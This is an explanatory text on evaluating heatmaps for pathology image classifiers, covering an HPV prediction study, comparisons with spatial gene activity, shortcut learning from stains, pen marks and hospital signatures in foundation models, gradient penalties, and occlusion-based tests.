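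Wulczyn and colleagues (2021) built a model that predicts survival from slides of colorectal cancer, then grouped similar-looking patches to see what it responded to. The group most closely linked to a high predicted risk showed clusters of tumour cells next to fat. An outline of the tumour would leave out the fat, which may be informative because it shows how far the tumour has grown. People could also learn to recognise the pattern, so researchers can test whether it predicts survival without the model.

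Researchers have also used heatmaps to find possible markers in the stroma, the connective tissue around a tumour. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues mention a study that used heatmaps to find visible signs of a pattern of gene activity in cancer-associated fibroblasts, the cells that produce much of this tissue. The pattern is associated with how patients respond to immunotherapy.

The outline of the tumour is the wrong reference for tasks like these, because it marks where the tumour cells are, while the model predicts a gene's activity, a patient's survival or the presence of a virus.

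### How one model predicted a virus

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes some cancers of the head and neck. Pathologists know a few visible signs of it, such as smaller tumour cells with dark nuclei and many lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) inside the tumour. A firm diagnosis still requires a stain for the protein p16 or a molecular test. Nobody can outline the virus on an ordinary slide, so there is no annotation to compare a heatmap with directly.

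Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used this task to examine what a model relies on. Their dataset had 412 cases, 42 of them HPV-positive, and the transformer model reached an AUC of 0.90. They explained the model with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which was the most faithful method for transformers in their patch-flipping tests. On each slide, they kept the 10% of patches with the highest LRP values.

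They used two programs to measure what was in these patches, instead of asking a pathologist what the patches looked like. One program divided each slide into tumour, border and other tissue, and the other sorted the cells into five types: tumour cells, inflammatory cells, connective tissue cells, normal epithelial cells and dead cells. For each slide, this gave the share of the highlighted cells that belonged to each type in each area. On average, 51.4% were tumour cells inside the tumour and 17.8% were inflammatory cells inside the tumour. Inflammatory cells outside the tumour averaged 4.9%, but the standard deviation was 12.4 percentage points, so a few slides must have had far more.

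The researchers then grouped the HPV-positive slides by these shares. They found four groups, plus one slide that fitted none of them.

| Group | What the highlighted patches contained | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Many inflammatory cells inside the tumour (43.8% of cells) | A known sign of HPV |
| G2 | Many inflammatory cells outside the tumour | The tumour came from the tonsil |
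| G3 | Mostly tumour cells (73.6%), few inflammatory cells | Perhaps a sign pathologists don't know |
| G4 | None of these features stood out | Unclear |

In the first group, a pathologist on the team looked at the heatmaps and confirmed that many lymphocytes had moved into the tumour. The model seems to have used a sign that pathologists also use.

The maps were most clearly off-target in the second group. All of its slides came from the tonsil, which is full of lymphocytes even in healthy people. HPV-related tumours often arise there, so the researchers suggest that the model may have learned to recognise the organ. This doesn't fit neatly into any of the four readings. The link between the tonsil and HPV is real and would hold at many hospitals, unlike a pen mark, but normal tonsil tissue is not a sign that a particular patient's tumour carries the virus. A model that relies on it would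 tend to score HPV-negative tonsil tumours too high and might miss HPV-positive tumours elsewhere in the head and neck. Comparing the model's scores for positive and negative tumours within the tonsil would show how well it can distinguish them without this clue.

In the third group, the pathologist found no typical sign of the virus on five HPV-positive slides and instead saw features of HPV-negative tumours, such as keratin, a tough protein also found in skin. The researchers say the model may have found patterns the pathologist did not recognise. That is possible, but the measurements don't identify such a pattern. They show that the highlighted patches were full of tumour cells, which could differ in the shape of their nuclei or merely in how the laboratory had stained them.

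A high share of one cell type in the highlighted patches also means little without that type's share on the rest of the slide. If 70% of all cells on a slide are tumour cells, ten per cent of patches picked at random would contain about 70% tumour cells too. Tonsil slides naturally have many inflammatory cells outside the tumour, so a random selection might produce something like the second group. Dividing each cell type's share in the highlighted patches by its share on the whole slide, as enrichment does for outlines, would correct for this.

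The researchers grouped the slides by their highlighted cells without using the organ, so finding that grouped slides share an origin is an unplanned check that counts in the study's favour. How surprising this is depends on how many of the 42 positive slides came from the tonsil.

### Comparing a heatmap with gene activity

In their other example, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues replaced the pathologist's outline with spatial transcriptomics, a laboratory method that measures gene activity at many spots on a piece of tissue. If a model predicts a gene's activity from a slide, its heatmap should be high where the gene is active, whether or not a pathologist would mark that area as tumour.

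The researchers used slides from four breast cancer patients. Because four slides are too few to train a model, they cut each one into regions of up to 10 × 10 patches and added up the gene's activity within each region. They trained the model on the regions from three slides, using only these totals and not the activity at individual spots. They then made heatmaps for the regions of the fourth slide, put the regions back together, and compared each patch's heatmap value with the measured activity there.

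The model's predictions of the regional totals correlated with the measurements at 0.80 for *FASN*, a gene involved in making fatty acids, and 0.75 for *ERBB2*, the gene for HER2, a protein that some breast cancer drugs target.

For *FASN*, the heatmaps from the three better methods (LRP, integrated gradients and Single) correlated with the gene's measured activity at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. On the fourth, two of the methods had a moderate correlation and LRP did not. The results for *ERBB2* were more mixed, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.64 on two slides, 0.29 to 0.35 on another, and about 0.15 on the last. Attention maps did worse than the other three for both genes, which agrees with the patch-flipping tests. Unlike those tests, this comparison uses measurements that are independent of the model.

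The agreement is encouraging, but it may have a less interesting explanation. If tumour cells express more *FASN* than the tissue around them, any map that highlights tumour will correlate with *FASN*, even if the model can't tell a tumour with high *FASN* activity from one with low activity. Measuring the correlation only within the tumour would rule this out, as would showing that the heatmap matches *FASN* better than it matches other genes active in the same tumour.

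The regional totals may also have raised the correlation. The model learned which regions had high activity overall, so a heatmap that only distinguished those regions from the others could still correlate with the measurements across the slide. Computing the correlation separately within each region would show whether the map locates activity more finely than the totals did.

The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems fair because it covered only four slides and two genes. They chose these genes partly because a model could predict them well, so the results may be better than they would be for a typical gene.

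### From an unexpected region to a finding

Almost any highlighted region can be explained afterwards. In the HPV study, inflammatory cells inside the tumour are a known sign of the virus, inflammatory cells outside it point to the tonsil, and tumour cells with little inflammation suggest a sign that nobody has described yet. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they cover nearly everything the model could have highlighted, so finding one that fits is only weak evidence that it is true. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues warn that people tend to read heatmaps in line with what they expect, and they present the groups as hypotheses.

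Measuring cells instead of describing them reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Five cell types in three areas give 15 shares to look at. If a follow-up study tested each of them at the usual 5% level and none was really connected with HPV, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1-0.95^{15}\approx 0.54$$

assuming that the tests were independent. Choosing one feature in advance, and testing it on slides that played no part in the choice, would bring the chance back to 5%.

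The explanation that the annotators missed something also needs testing, since it could be offered for any off-target peak. Suppose a pathologist examines 100 places where a map peaked outside the outline and 100 randomly chosen control spots at similar distances from it, without knowing which is which. If there is tumour at 12 of the peaks and 2 of the controls, the classifier has found tumour that the annotators missed, but that explains only about an eighth of its off-target peaks. Without the controls, a pathologist who knew that the model had flagged every spot might see tumour where there was none.

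Re-examining only the cases in which the model's output differed from the annotation also biases the evaluation, because every correction improves the model's score, while errors shared by the model and the annotators stay in the data. Litjens and colleagues corrected so few slides after their search that the effect on CAMELYON must have been tiny, but a team that repeatedly revised its outlines to match the heatmaps would end up comparing the model with its own output. Reviewing a random sample of slides, including those where the model's output matched the annotation, avoids this.

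The most convincing test of a proposed new sign of disease is whether pathologists can use it themselves, without the heatmap. In the case of the five unusual HPV slides, if the model really uses a feature of the tumour cells that pathologists have overlooked, researchers should be able to describe that feature, teach it to pathologists, and have them sort tumours from another hospital by eye. Comparing their answers with the p16 stain would then show whether they did better than chance.

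## When the classifier relies on a shortcut

In the HPV study, the tonsil had a real connection with the virus, but other features predict a label only because of how people collected or processed the slides. A pen mark, a fold in the tissue or one laboratory's shade of pink stain can raise the tumour score as reliably as a metastasis if it regularly appears with tumour in the training data.

### How an irrelevant feature becomes predictive

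Pathologists sometimes mark a suspicious area on the glass with a pen. If the ink is still there when the slide is scanned, it will appear more often on tumour slides than on normal ones, and a network can learn to use it as a sign of tumour. The review *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology* lists pen markings among the artefacts that often need to be removed from digitised slides.

Folds and tears have no such link with tumour, but one can arise by chance in a small dataset. Suppose five of ten slides show tumour and three of the ten have a fold. The chance that all three folded slides show tumour is one in twelve. If 50 of 100 slides show tumour and 30 have a fold, the chance that all 30 folded slides show tumour is below one in a billion.

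More slides don't help when the shortcut comes from a link between hospital and diagnosis. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which does little harm if each contributes the same mix of cases. But a referral centre may send mostly cancers and a screening programme mostly healthy tissue. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. Hospital A supplied 90% of the tumour patches and 10% of the normal ones, and hospital B supplied the rest. A classifier that recognised only the hospital would be right for 90% of the patches.

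A classifier that recognises both the hospital and the tissue does best on these data by combining them. If the two kinds of evidence are otherwise unrelated, the odds of tumour are the product of two ratios. For a patch from hospital B whose tissue is four times as typical of tumour as of normal tissue, they are

$$\frac{P(\text{tumour})}{P(\text{normal})}=4\times\frac{0.10}{0.90}\approx 0.44$$

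This is a probability of 31%, so the classifier labels the patch normal despite how the tissue looks. That is the best prediction available from the training data, so training does not correct it. Testing on cases from the same two hospitals, in the same mix, does not reveal the error either, because it appears only when the mix changes.

### Three flawed training sets

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) trained tumour classifiers on data with known flaws and examined whether heatmaps would reveal them. They used GoogLeNet on patches of 200 × 200 pixels and explained its predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which gave each pixel a relevance score. Pixels with positive scores supported a prediction of cancer, and those with negative scores counted against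 it.

In one dataset of 2,116 breast tissue patches, every label depended only on the cell in the centre. A network trained on these patches concentrated its heatmaps on the centre. It did well on test patches with the same layout but sometimes missed cancer elsewhere in new tissue. The researchers trained a second network on random crops of 120 × 120 pixels, so the cell that determined the label was no longer always in the middle. Its heatmaps spread more evenly across the patch.

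This resembles the labelling rule in PatchCamelyon. GoogLeNet, like a ResNet, can follow such a rule only if its earlier layers encode some information about position. Because the second network serves as a comparison, the central focus can't be explained just by central pixels having more influence on the network in general.

Hägele and colleagues report that the correction improved the AUC by 5%. This AUC measures how well the maps' pixel scores separated cancer cells from other cells on seven larger tiles in which a pathologist had labelled the cells. The better maps fit the observation that the first network missed off-centre cancer, but they don't show how many more patches the second network classified correctly.

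To test a flaw that affects only one class, Hägele and colleagues replaced a square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner of every cancer patch with a single colour, chosen to blend in with the stain. The network classified the test patches, which had the same square, with 100% accuracy. Its heatmaps highlighted the corner instead of the cells, as did the average map for the class. The square covers 0.06% of the patch and was hardly visible in some images. A Grad-CAM cell for this network is about 40 times as large as the square, so Grad-CAM could at best have marked the corner without showing what was in it. The researchers recommend pixel-level maps for this reason.

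In the third experiment, the researchers removed all necrosis (dead tissue) from a set of melanoma patches and trained a network on the rest, because annotators may leave out tissue that they consider irrelevant. Across five tiles containing necrosis, the network's heatmaps gave positive scores, meaning evidence of cancer, to about half of the necrotic areas on average. A network trained with necrosis included gave these areas much steadier scores and distinguished the cancer in the example tile from the rest.

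The network had never learned to handle necrotic tissue. This failure is not a shortcut in the sense used here, because no feature stood in for the disease during training. In such a case, an off-target map is a direct warning, because it highlights the part of the slide that the network gets wrong.

The melanoma classifier, one of the unmanipulated networks, had a less clear-cut problem. On two of the five evaluation tiles, it gave small positive scores to lymphocytes that had moved into the tumour. Without those tiles, the AUC for finding cancer cells was 94%. Hägele and colleagues warn that if most tumours in the training data contain lymphocytes and normal tissue rarely does, a network may learn to detect lymphocytes instead of cancer. Lymphocytes can therefore be a real sign of disease or a shortcut, depending on how much the network relies on them where they are misleading, as in inflamed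 skin without cancer.

The researchers conclude that a single affected image can be enough to reveal a bias, without a large labelled test set. This is plausible for the corner square, but they had put the square there themselves and knew which patches to look at and what a map would look like without the bias.

### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Many slide classifiers use foundation models as patch encoders. These models train without labels and learn whatever recurs in the images, including the effects of each laboratory's staining and scanning, even though their training slides come from many hospitals.

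Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine foundation models in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* They trained simple classifiers to predict the hospital a tissue patch came from, using only the models' features. On CAMELYON16, which comes from two hospitals, a linear classifier was almost perfect for every model. On lung cancer slides from five sources, where guessing would give about 20%, its accuracy exceeded 90% for most models. Stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of all patches to a common standard, made the hospital harder to predict, but the linear classifier still reached over 97% on CAMELYON16 and over 80% on the lung slides for most models. Part of the hospital signature must therefore come from something other than overall colour, such as slice thickness or scan sharpness.

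In a second experiment, Kömen and colleagues tested whether a tumour classifier would use this information. They trained linear classifiers on CAMELYON16 features and varied how strongly the label correlated with the hospital. In the balanced version, each hospital supplied as many tumour patches as normal ones. At the other extreme, all 15,000 tumour patches came from one hospital and all 15,000 normal patches from the other. The test set always reversed this pairing, with normal patches from the first hospital and tumour patches from the second.

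Classifiers trained on balanced data were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy dropped markedly when five sixths of the tumour patches came from one hospital, and it fell below chance under complete confounding. A classifier that relied only on the tissue would have kept its accuracy in this test, while one that relied only on the hospital would have been wrong on every patch. Accuracy below 50% means that the hospital influenced the prediction more than the tissue did in most patches, even though every tumour patch lay entirely within an annotated metastasis. Stain normalisation improved accuracy, but not enough to raise it above chance.

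A model's features can also encode the hospital without doing much harm. The newer models in the comparison had stronger hospital signatures than the older ones, yet their tumour classifiers were slightly more robust to moderate confounding. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, varied the staining and the scanner and found encouraging robustness in several foundation models, especially when the training data included a few slides with different staining. These results fit the arithmetic above, where a hospital's signature does much more harm if it predicts the label in the training data than if it doesn't.

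In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong and colleagues (2025) traced mistakes about cancer type to images of other classes from the same hospital. They also introduced the robustness index, which counts two kinds of nearest neighbours for each patch in the encoder's feature space: patches of the same tissue class from another hospital, and patches of another class from the same hospital. The index is now the first kind's share of the total, so 1 means that all the counted neighbours match in tissue class but not hospital, and 0 means that they all match in hospital but not tissue class.

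*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) presents PathoROB, a public benchmark centred on this index. All 20 models tested had robustness deficits. Correcting the images or features afterwards reduced the risk of serious diagnostic errors but did not remove it. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that led the work, describes a clearly malignant patch that a classifier confidently called normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. Some of the researchers work for Aignostics, a company that uses the benchmark to promote its own foundation model, so the independent results are useful.

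Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, provide some. They point out that on the CAMELYON patches the index ignores more than half of the data, because most patches have neither kind of informative neighbour close by. Their alternative gives every patch $i$ a score. It searches outwards until it has found the five nearest patches of each kind and compares their mean distances:

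$$m_i=\frac{d_{\text{same hospital, other tissue}}-d_{\text{same tissue, other hospital}}}{d_{\text{same hospital, other tissue}}+d_{\text{same tissue, other hospital}}}$$

If a tumour patch is at a distance of 0.2 from normal patches of its own hospital and 0.3 from tumour patches of another, its margin is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.2. Here the hospital affects these distances more than the disease does. The table shows five of the encoders on the CAMELYON patches, with the accuracy of predicting each patch's tissue or hospital from its nearest neighbours.

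| Encoder | Tumour or normal | Hospital | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (everyday photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

The pathology encoders had similar accuracy on the tumour task, but their margins differed widely. DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday photographs, was the weakest at recognising tumour, yet it had a better median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders. Every encoder had some patches where the hospital signal dominated.

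Grisi and colleagues then trained classifiers on increasingly confounded data. Encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on CAMELYON patches from hospitals in the training data and 0.64 on patches from other hospitals. A low margin is therefore a useful warning before anyone trains a tumour classifier. But calculating the margin requires a hospital label for every patch, and it can't detect a confounder nobody has recorded.

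### A shortcut outside the lungs

Some shortcuts are visible on a heatmap. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that their networks could detect the disease on chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined classifiers of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and found that they seemed accurate but failed at new hospitals.

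The training data made this likely. Because the disease was new, developers often combined COVID-19 images from one source with negative images from another. A network can solve the task by learning to tell the two sources apart. Janizek calls this way of combining data "worst-case confounding" in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), and it is the extreme case in the experiment on tumour patches.

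The saliency maps often highlighted the margins of the image, including the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. Hospitals use different markers, so the letters help identify where an image came from. They can't show pneumonia, so the classifiers were probably not detecting a subtle sign of disease there. When the researchers swapped the markers between images, the classifiers' output changed. This is evidence beyond the maps that the classifiers used the markers.

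DeGrave and colleagues add that testing at another hospital may not reveal such a shortcut. If the new hospital's COVID-19 images share a feature with the old ones, for instance because sick patients lie down for a portable X-ray, the classifier can stay accurate by using the same shortcut.

### When the shortcut lies on the tumour

When a classifier relies on a letter on a radiograph, the saliency map highlights the letter, and anyone can see that something is wrong. Reliance on staining is harder to spot because the stain colours the tumour along with everything else, so the map can look entirely sensible.

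The lymph-node patch shows how. Suppose the ResNet-50 has learned that one hospital's stain goes with tumour, and this adds 0.10 to the Grad-CAM value of all 49 grid cells. The tumour cells themselves add another 0.05 in the 10 cells inside the pathologist's outline. If the constant $b$ is zero, the tumour score is

$$S=49\times 0.10+10\times 0.05=4.9+0.5=5.4$$

About 91% of the score comes from the stain, but the map's highest values, 0.15, all lie inside the outline, so the patch counts as a hit in the pointing game. Some programs set the lowest value on the map to zero before colouring it. The stain's contribution then disappears from the image, only the ten outlined cells remain, and the IoU is 1.

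A real stain signature would be less even, which could make the map more misleading. A network that recognises a hospital by the blue-purple of its haematoxylin will find most of that colour where nuclei are large and crowded, which is often in the tumour. Healthy lymphocytes are also densely packed in a lymph node, so the colour may separate tumour from surrounding tissue less clearly there than in fat or connective tissue.

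The confounding experiment on CAMELYON16 is a more extreme example, although Kömen and colleagues made no heatmaps. All their tumour patches lay completely inside the annotated metastases, so any map of such a patch, even a random one, would have its peak and its whole score inside the outline. The maps would therefore agree 100% with the annotation even for a classifier that judged these patches mostly by which hospital they came from.

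So an off-target map is suspicious and an on-target map reassuring only with respect to shortcuts that have their own location in the image. An accurate map can reveal reliance on a pen mark beside the tumour, but not on staining, scan sharpness or image compression, because these affect the tissue's appearance everywhere.

### Shortcuts nobody is looking for

In most of these examples, the researchers knew what the shortcut was before they looked at the maps, but a hospital that buys a classifier usually doesn't know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using radiographs and photographs of dogs. They added an artificial signal (a small text tag, a stripe or a blur of the background) to the training images of one class so they could confirm that the resulting model relied on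 it.

They then examined whether explanations would help someone detect the signal without already knowing about it. Besides saliency maps, they tested a method that measures a network's response to human-defined concepts and one that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. None was effective when the signal was unknown, and blur was especially hard to detect. Saliency maps could also suggest that a model depended on the signal when it did not.

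Saliency maps can fail to reveal a shortcut partly because the images a user examines may not contain it. A network can rely heavily on a text tag, but its map of an image without a tag has no tag to highlight. Unless the tag's absence changes the map elsewhere, the map may look much like that of a sound model. Blur is hard to identify even when it is present, because the colours on a map don't distinguish an object from its sharpness. A bright area on a blurred background looks as if the network is responding to whatever the background shows.

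This is compatible with the finding of Hägele and colleagues that one affected patch reveals the bias, because their corner square was visible, local and present in the patch they examined, and they already knew about it. Blur is not local, and a tag may be absent from the images examined. Staining in a pathology slide would probably behave more like blur.

Rare shortcuts present a further problem, since a user who looks at a handful of maps may never meet one. In a well-known collection of photographs, about a fifth of the horse images carried a watermark that classifiers learned to use. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, propose to combine the maps of many images. Software divides each photograph into named parts, such as "mane", "hooves" or "watermark", and computes the average saliency of each part:

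$$\bar a_k=\frac{1}{|M_k|}\sum_{i\in M_k} L_i$$

Here $M_k$ is the set of pixels in part $k$ and $L_i$ is the saliency of pixel $i$. Averaging these values over all images shows which parts matter most, wherever they appear. In a test with artificial watermarks placed in random corners, the watermark had an average saliency of 0.0135 per pixel, and the next-highest part, the mane, had 0.0051.

A pathology version could use names such as "tumour", "fat", "fold" and "ink", and would catch a pen mark that appears on only a few slides. But someone would have to think of including ink, or the software would have to recognise it unprompted. A stain can't have its own row in the table because it isn't a distinct region of the image.

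### Penalising saliency outside the annotation

If a map shows that a network relies on the wrong area, an obvious remedy is to train it not to. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced a widely used way of doing this in *Right for the Right Reasons*. It requires a mask for each training image, with $M_{ni}=1$ for every pixel $i$ of image $n$ that should not matter and 0 for the rest. In a tumour patch, the mask would be everything outside the pathologist's outline. The network then minimises

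$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{n,c}y_{nc}\log p_{nc}+\lambda\sum_{n,i}\left(M_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_c\log p_{nc}\right)^2+\mu\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual classification error, where $p_{nc}$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ and $y_{nc}$ is 1 for the correct class. The second term penalises the gradient of the log probabilities with respect to each pixel $x_{ni}$ wherever the mask is 1. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. With a larger $\lambda$, training puts more weight on where the network's evidence lies and less on fitting the labels.

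With two classes, the penalised gradient equals $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. The penalty therefore has its full effect on patches that the network classifies confidently and no effect at $p=0.5$.

The method can work well against a pen mark or a corner square, which lies outside the outline and doesn't resemble anything inside it. But it has two gaps, each of which allows the saliency map to improve while the network still relies on the shortcut.

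A gradient describes only very small changes in the image, so it can miss the effect of a large one. Let $t$ be 0 in images without a tag and 1 in images with one, and suppose the tag contributes $6(3t^2-2t^3)$ to the tumour score. The contribution is 0 without the tag and 6 with it, but its slope, $36(t-t^2)$, is zero in both cases. The gradient penalty therefore does not discourage the classifier from using the tag, and a gradient map would not highlight it, even though the tag may decide the diagnosis.

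In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue that gradient penalties work only if the network is very smooth, and that this smoothness reduces accuracy. They instead train the network to keep its prediction stable when the irrelevant region changes, which performed better than earlier methods on artificial and real benchmarks. In the example above, a change large enough to remove the tag would expose the drop from 6 to 0.

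The other gap is the stain. Imagine a simple classifier for patches in which the lesion always occupies the same 10 of the 49 grid cells. One hospital's tint has the value $t=1$ in every cell and the other's has $t=-1$. A classifier that scores each patch at four times its average tint has a gradient of 4/49 in every cell, so the penalty objects to 39 of them. It can avoid the penalty by averaging over the ten lesion cells alone:

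$$S_{\text{before}}=\frac{4}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49}t=4t,\qquad S_{\text{after}}=\frac{4}{10}\sum_{i\in\text{lesion}}t=4t$$

The scores are identical for every patch, and so are the errors at a new hospital, but the share of the gradient map inside the annotation has risen from 20% to 100%. Relying on tint while keeping the gradient map inside the annotation would be harder on real slides, where lesions vary in position, because the network would have to find lesion-like tissue before measuring its tint. It would be easy on a chest radiograph, where the lungs are always in about the same place.

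### Does a better map mean better generalisation?

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) compares several training methods that use experts' masks to discourage a network from relying on the surroundings. Some penalise gradients outside the mask. Another encourages the network's internal activations to stay the same whether or not the surroundings are visible. The tests included chest radiographs from different sources, with diagnosis correlated with source in the training data.

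Several of the mask-based methods generalised better than ordinary training when the data shifted between training and testing. But the networks whose maps moved furthest towards the annotated region did not consistently generalise best. Viviano and colleagues conclude that poor generalisation may not always come from a specific region of the image, and they question both using masks to correct maps and using maps to diagnose the problem.

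The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Maps may still be useful against a shortcut with a definite location, such as the side marker on a radiograph. But the result does mean that a developer can't report improved overlap with the annotation as evidence that a classifier will work at a new hospital.

Later work mostly supports this. In the brain MRI study by Akter and colleagues, overlap with the tumour improved without a consistent gain in faithfulness, although the training used no tumour masks. The 2023 perturbation results are some evidence against this view, because they show that better use of the same masks can improve performance. But that method changes how the network responds to the surroundings, so its results are weak evidence on whether a better-looking map is a sign of success.

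Hinns and Martens trained one network on photographs in which each human activity had a typical setting, such as climbers on rock walls, and another on data with more varied settings. For all three activities they show, the second network's maps gave more weight to the person, and the network generally relied less on the setting. So when better data weaken a visible shortcut, the maps can reflect the change. But Viviano and colleagues found that a corrected map doesn't reliably indicate a weaker shortcut.

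The most substantial recent improvement on hospital signatures used no lesion outlines or heatmaps. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten pathology encoders to be less sensitive to staining and scanners. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and performance on most other tasks improved slightly. Before retraining, the features of one encoder, Phikon-v2, clustered by scanner. Three Dutch hospitals with the same scanner model formed one cluster, and the other two hospitals each formed their own. After retraining, patches from different hospitals mixed and separated into tumour and normal tissue, even though none of these hospitals had contributed to the retraining.

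Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, which developed the method. The improvement was uneven. On the CAMELYON patches, the index rose from 0.02 to 0.70 for Phikon-v2 but reached only 0.24 for the older Phikon. A tumour classifier built on the older encoder could still learn to use the hospital as a cue for tumour if its training data linked the two, and an outline-based penalty on its heatmaps would do little to prevent this.

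## Tests that tell the four readings apart

In the lymph-node patch, six of the ten highlighted grid cells lie outside the pathologist's outline, and one of them holds the peak. The map alone can't show whether it misreports the model, the annotators missed some tumour, or the model uses a real sign of disease or a shortcut. Six checks narrow this down:

1. Make a second map with a different kind of method.
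2. Cover the marked tissue outside the outline and run the classifier again.
3. Cover the annotated lesion instead, and then both regions together.
4. Show the classifier each region without the other.
5. Ask a pathologist who hasn't seen the map to re-examine the tissue, with a special stain if possible.
6. Repeat the covering tests on slides from another hospital.

### A second map

Grad-CAM uses gradients, whereas perturbation methods such as occlusion and LIME change the image and measure how the output changes, so they are unlikely to share Grad-CAM's faults. Innani and colleagues recommend reporting at least one method of each kind and describing where the two disagree. In their view, agreement strengthens the evidence, while disagreement suggests either an artefact of one method or ambiguous reasoning by the model, which a pathologist should review.

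If an occlusion map of the lymph-node patch peaks inside the lesion, the Grad-CAM peak becomes doubtful. Agreement between the two maps is weaker evidence that the Grad-CAM peak is right, because both methods can be wrong. HiResCAM would be useless as the second method here, since it produces the same map as Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50. Reporting the distance between the two peaks and the number of highlighted cells the maps share would describe any disagreement better than only printing the maps side by side.

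### Covering the marked tissue and the lesion

Suppose the classifier gives the patch a tumour probability of 0.94. The table shows three possible results of covering the six marked cells outside the outline, the ten cells of the lesion, or all sixteen. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Covered region | Map misled | Model depends on the marked tissue | Redundant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
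| Marked tissue | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Lesion | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

In the first case, the prediction depends heavily on the lesion and hardly at all on the marked tissue. This can happen even with a ResNet-50, because the filters at the marked positions may have responded to nearby tumour nuclei, or the marked tissue may have raised both class scores equally. Either way, the map would mislead someone who used it to find the tissue behind the prediction.

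In the second case, the results are the opposite, so the model does depend on the marked tissue, as the map indicated. This leaves open whether that tissue is tumour the annotators missed, a real sign of disease or a shortcut.

In the third case, either region keeps the probability high while the other is covered. Someone who covered only the marked tissue would wrongly conclude that the model ignores it, so the combined test is worth the extra run.

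Probabilities near 1 can also hide a large effect. When the probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.99, the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall by half, from 9.2 to 4.6. Log odds are therefore better to compare than probabilities. With two classes, they equal the difference between the class scores.

The lesion is also larger than the marked tissue (a fifth of the patch versus an eighth), so covering it would probably change the classifier's output more even if every cell mattered equally. Each test therefore needs a control that covers an area of unremarkable tissue with the same shape and number of cells.

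### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve extends the covering test to the whole map. The software covers the highest-scoring area first, then the next highest, and records the tumour probability $f(p)$ after covering a share $p$ of the area. The usual summary is the area under the curve:

$$\text{AUC}=\int_0^1 f(p)\,dp$$

A low area under the deletion curve means that the probability fell early, as it should if the map ranks the regions correctly. An insertion curve starts with everything covered and restores the highest-scoring regions first, so a high value is better. Patch flipping applies deletion to slides. Jung and colleagues evaluated their evidence-selecting model with insertion curves, and the area under the curve averaged 0.86 for lung cancer, 0.83 for breast cancer and 0.81 for prostate cancer.

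These areas are better for comparing methods over many images than for investigating one peak. In the lymph-node patch, the ten highlighted cells account for only the first fifth of a curve that covers the whole patch. A map with a misplaced peak could still have a good area if it ranked the remaining cells well, so the first few steps are worth examining separately.

### What to put in the gap

A network always receives a complete image, so something has to replace the covered tissue. A black or grey square is easy to produce but does not resemble anything on a tissue slide, and the network may respond to the square itself. Suppose covering the lesion with a grey square lowers the probability to 0.41, but covering an equal area of ordinary tissue lowers it to 0.45. Most of the drop then comes from the grey square, and the test shows little about the lesion.

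Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, measured how much the choice of fill matters. They trained a ResNet-50 to find tumour in CAMELYON16 patches, with 98.6% accuracy, and made heatmaps of 100 tumour patches with Grad-CAM and six related methods. They divided each heatmap into five levels of importance and covered the top four in turn, using six different fills. Their own fill came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that they had trained only on normal tissue. The model fills a gap with new content that fits the surroundings, which is called inpainting.

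The table gives the results for Grad-CAM. The distance from the original is measured with LPIPS, which compares the features that another neural network extracts from two images. This distance applies to patches with all four levels covered.

| Fill | Replacement | Distance from the original | Area under the deletion curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black pixels | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| Mean | Average pixel value of the dataset | 0.452 | 0.423 |
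| Histogram | Random draws from the patch's own pixel values | 0.462 | 0.432 |
| Neighbouring pixels | Weighted mix of the surroundings, plus noise | 0.454 | 0.427 |
| Blur | Blurred version of the same tissue | 0.390 | 0.536 |
| Inpainting | Generated normal tissue | 0.218 | 0.599 |

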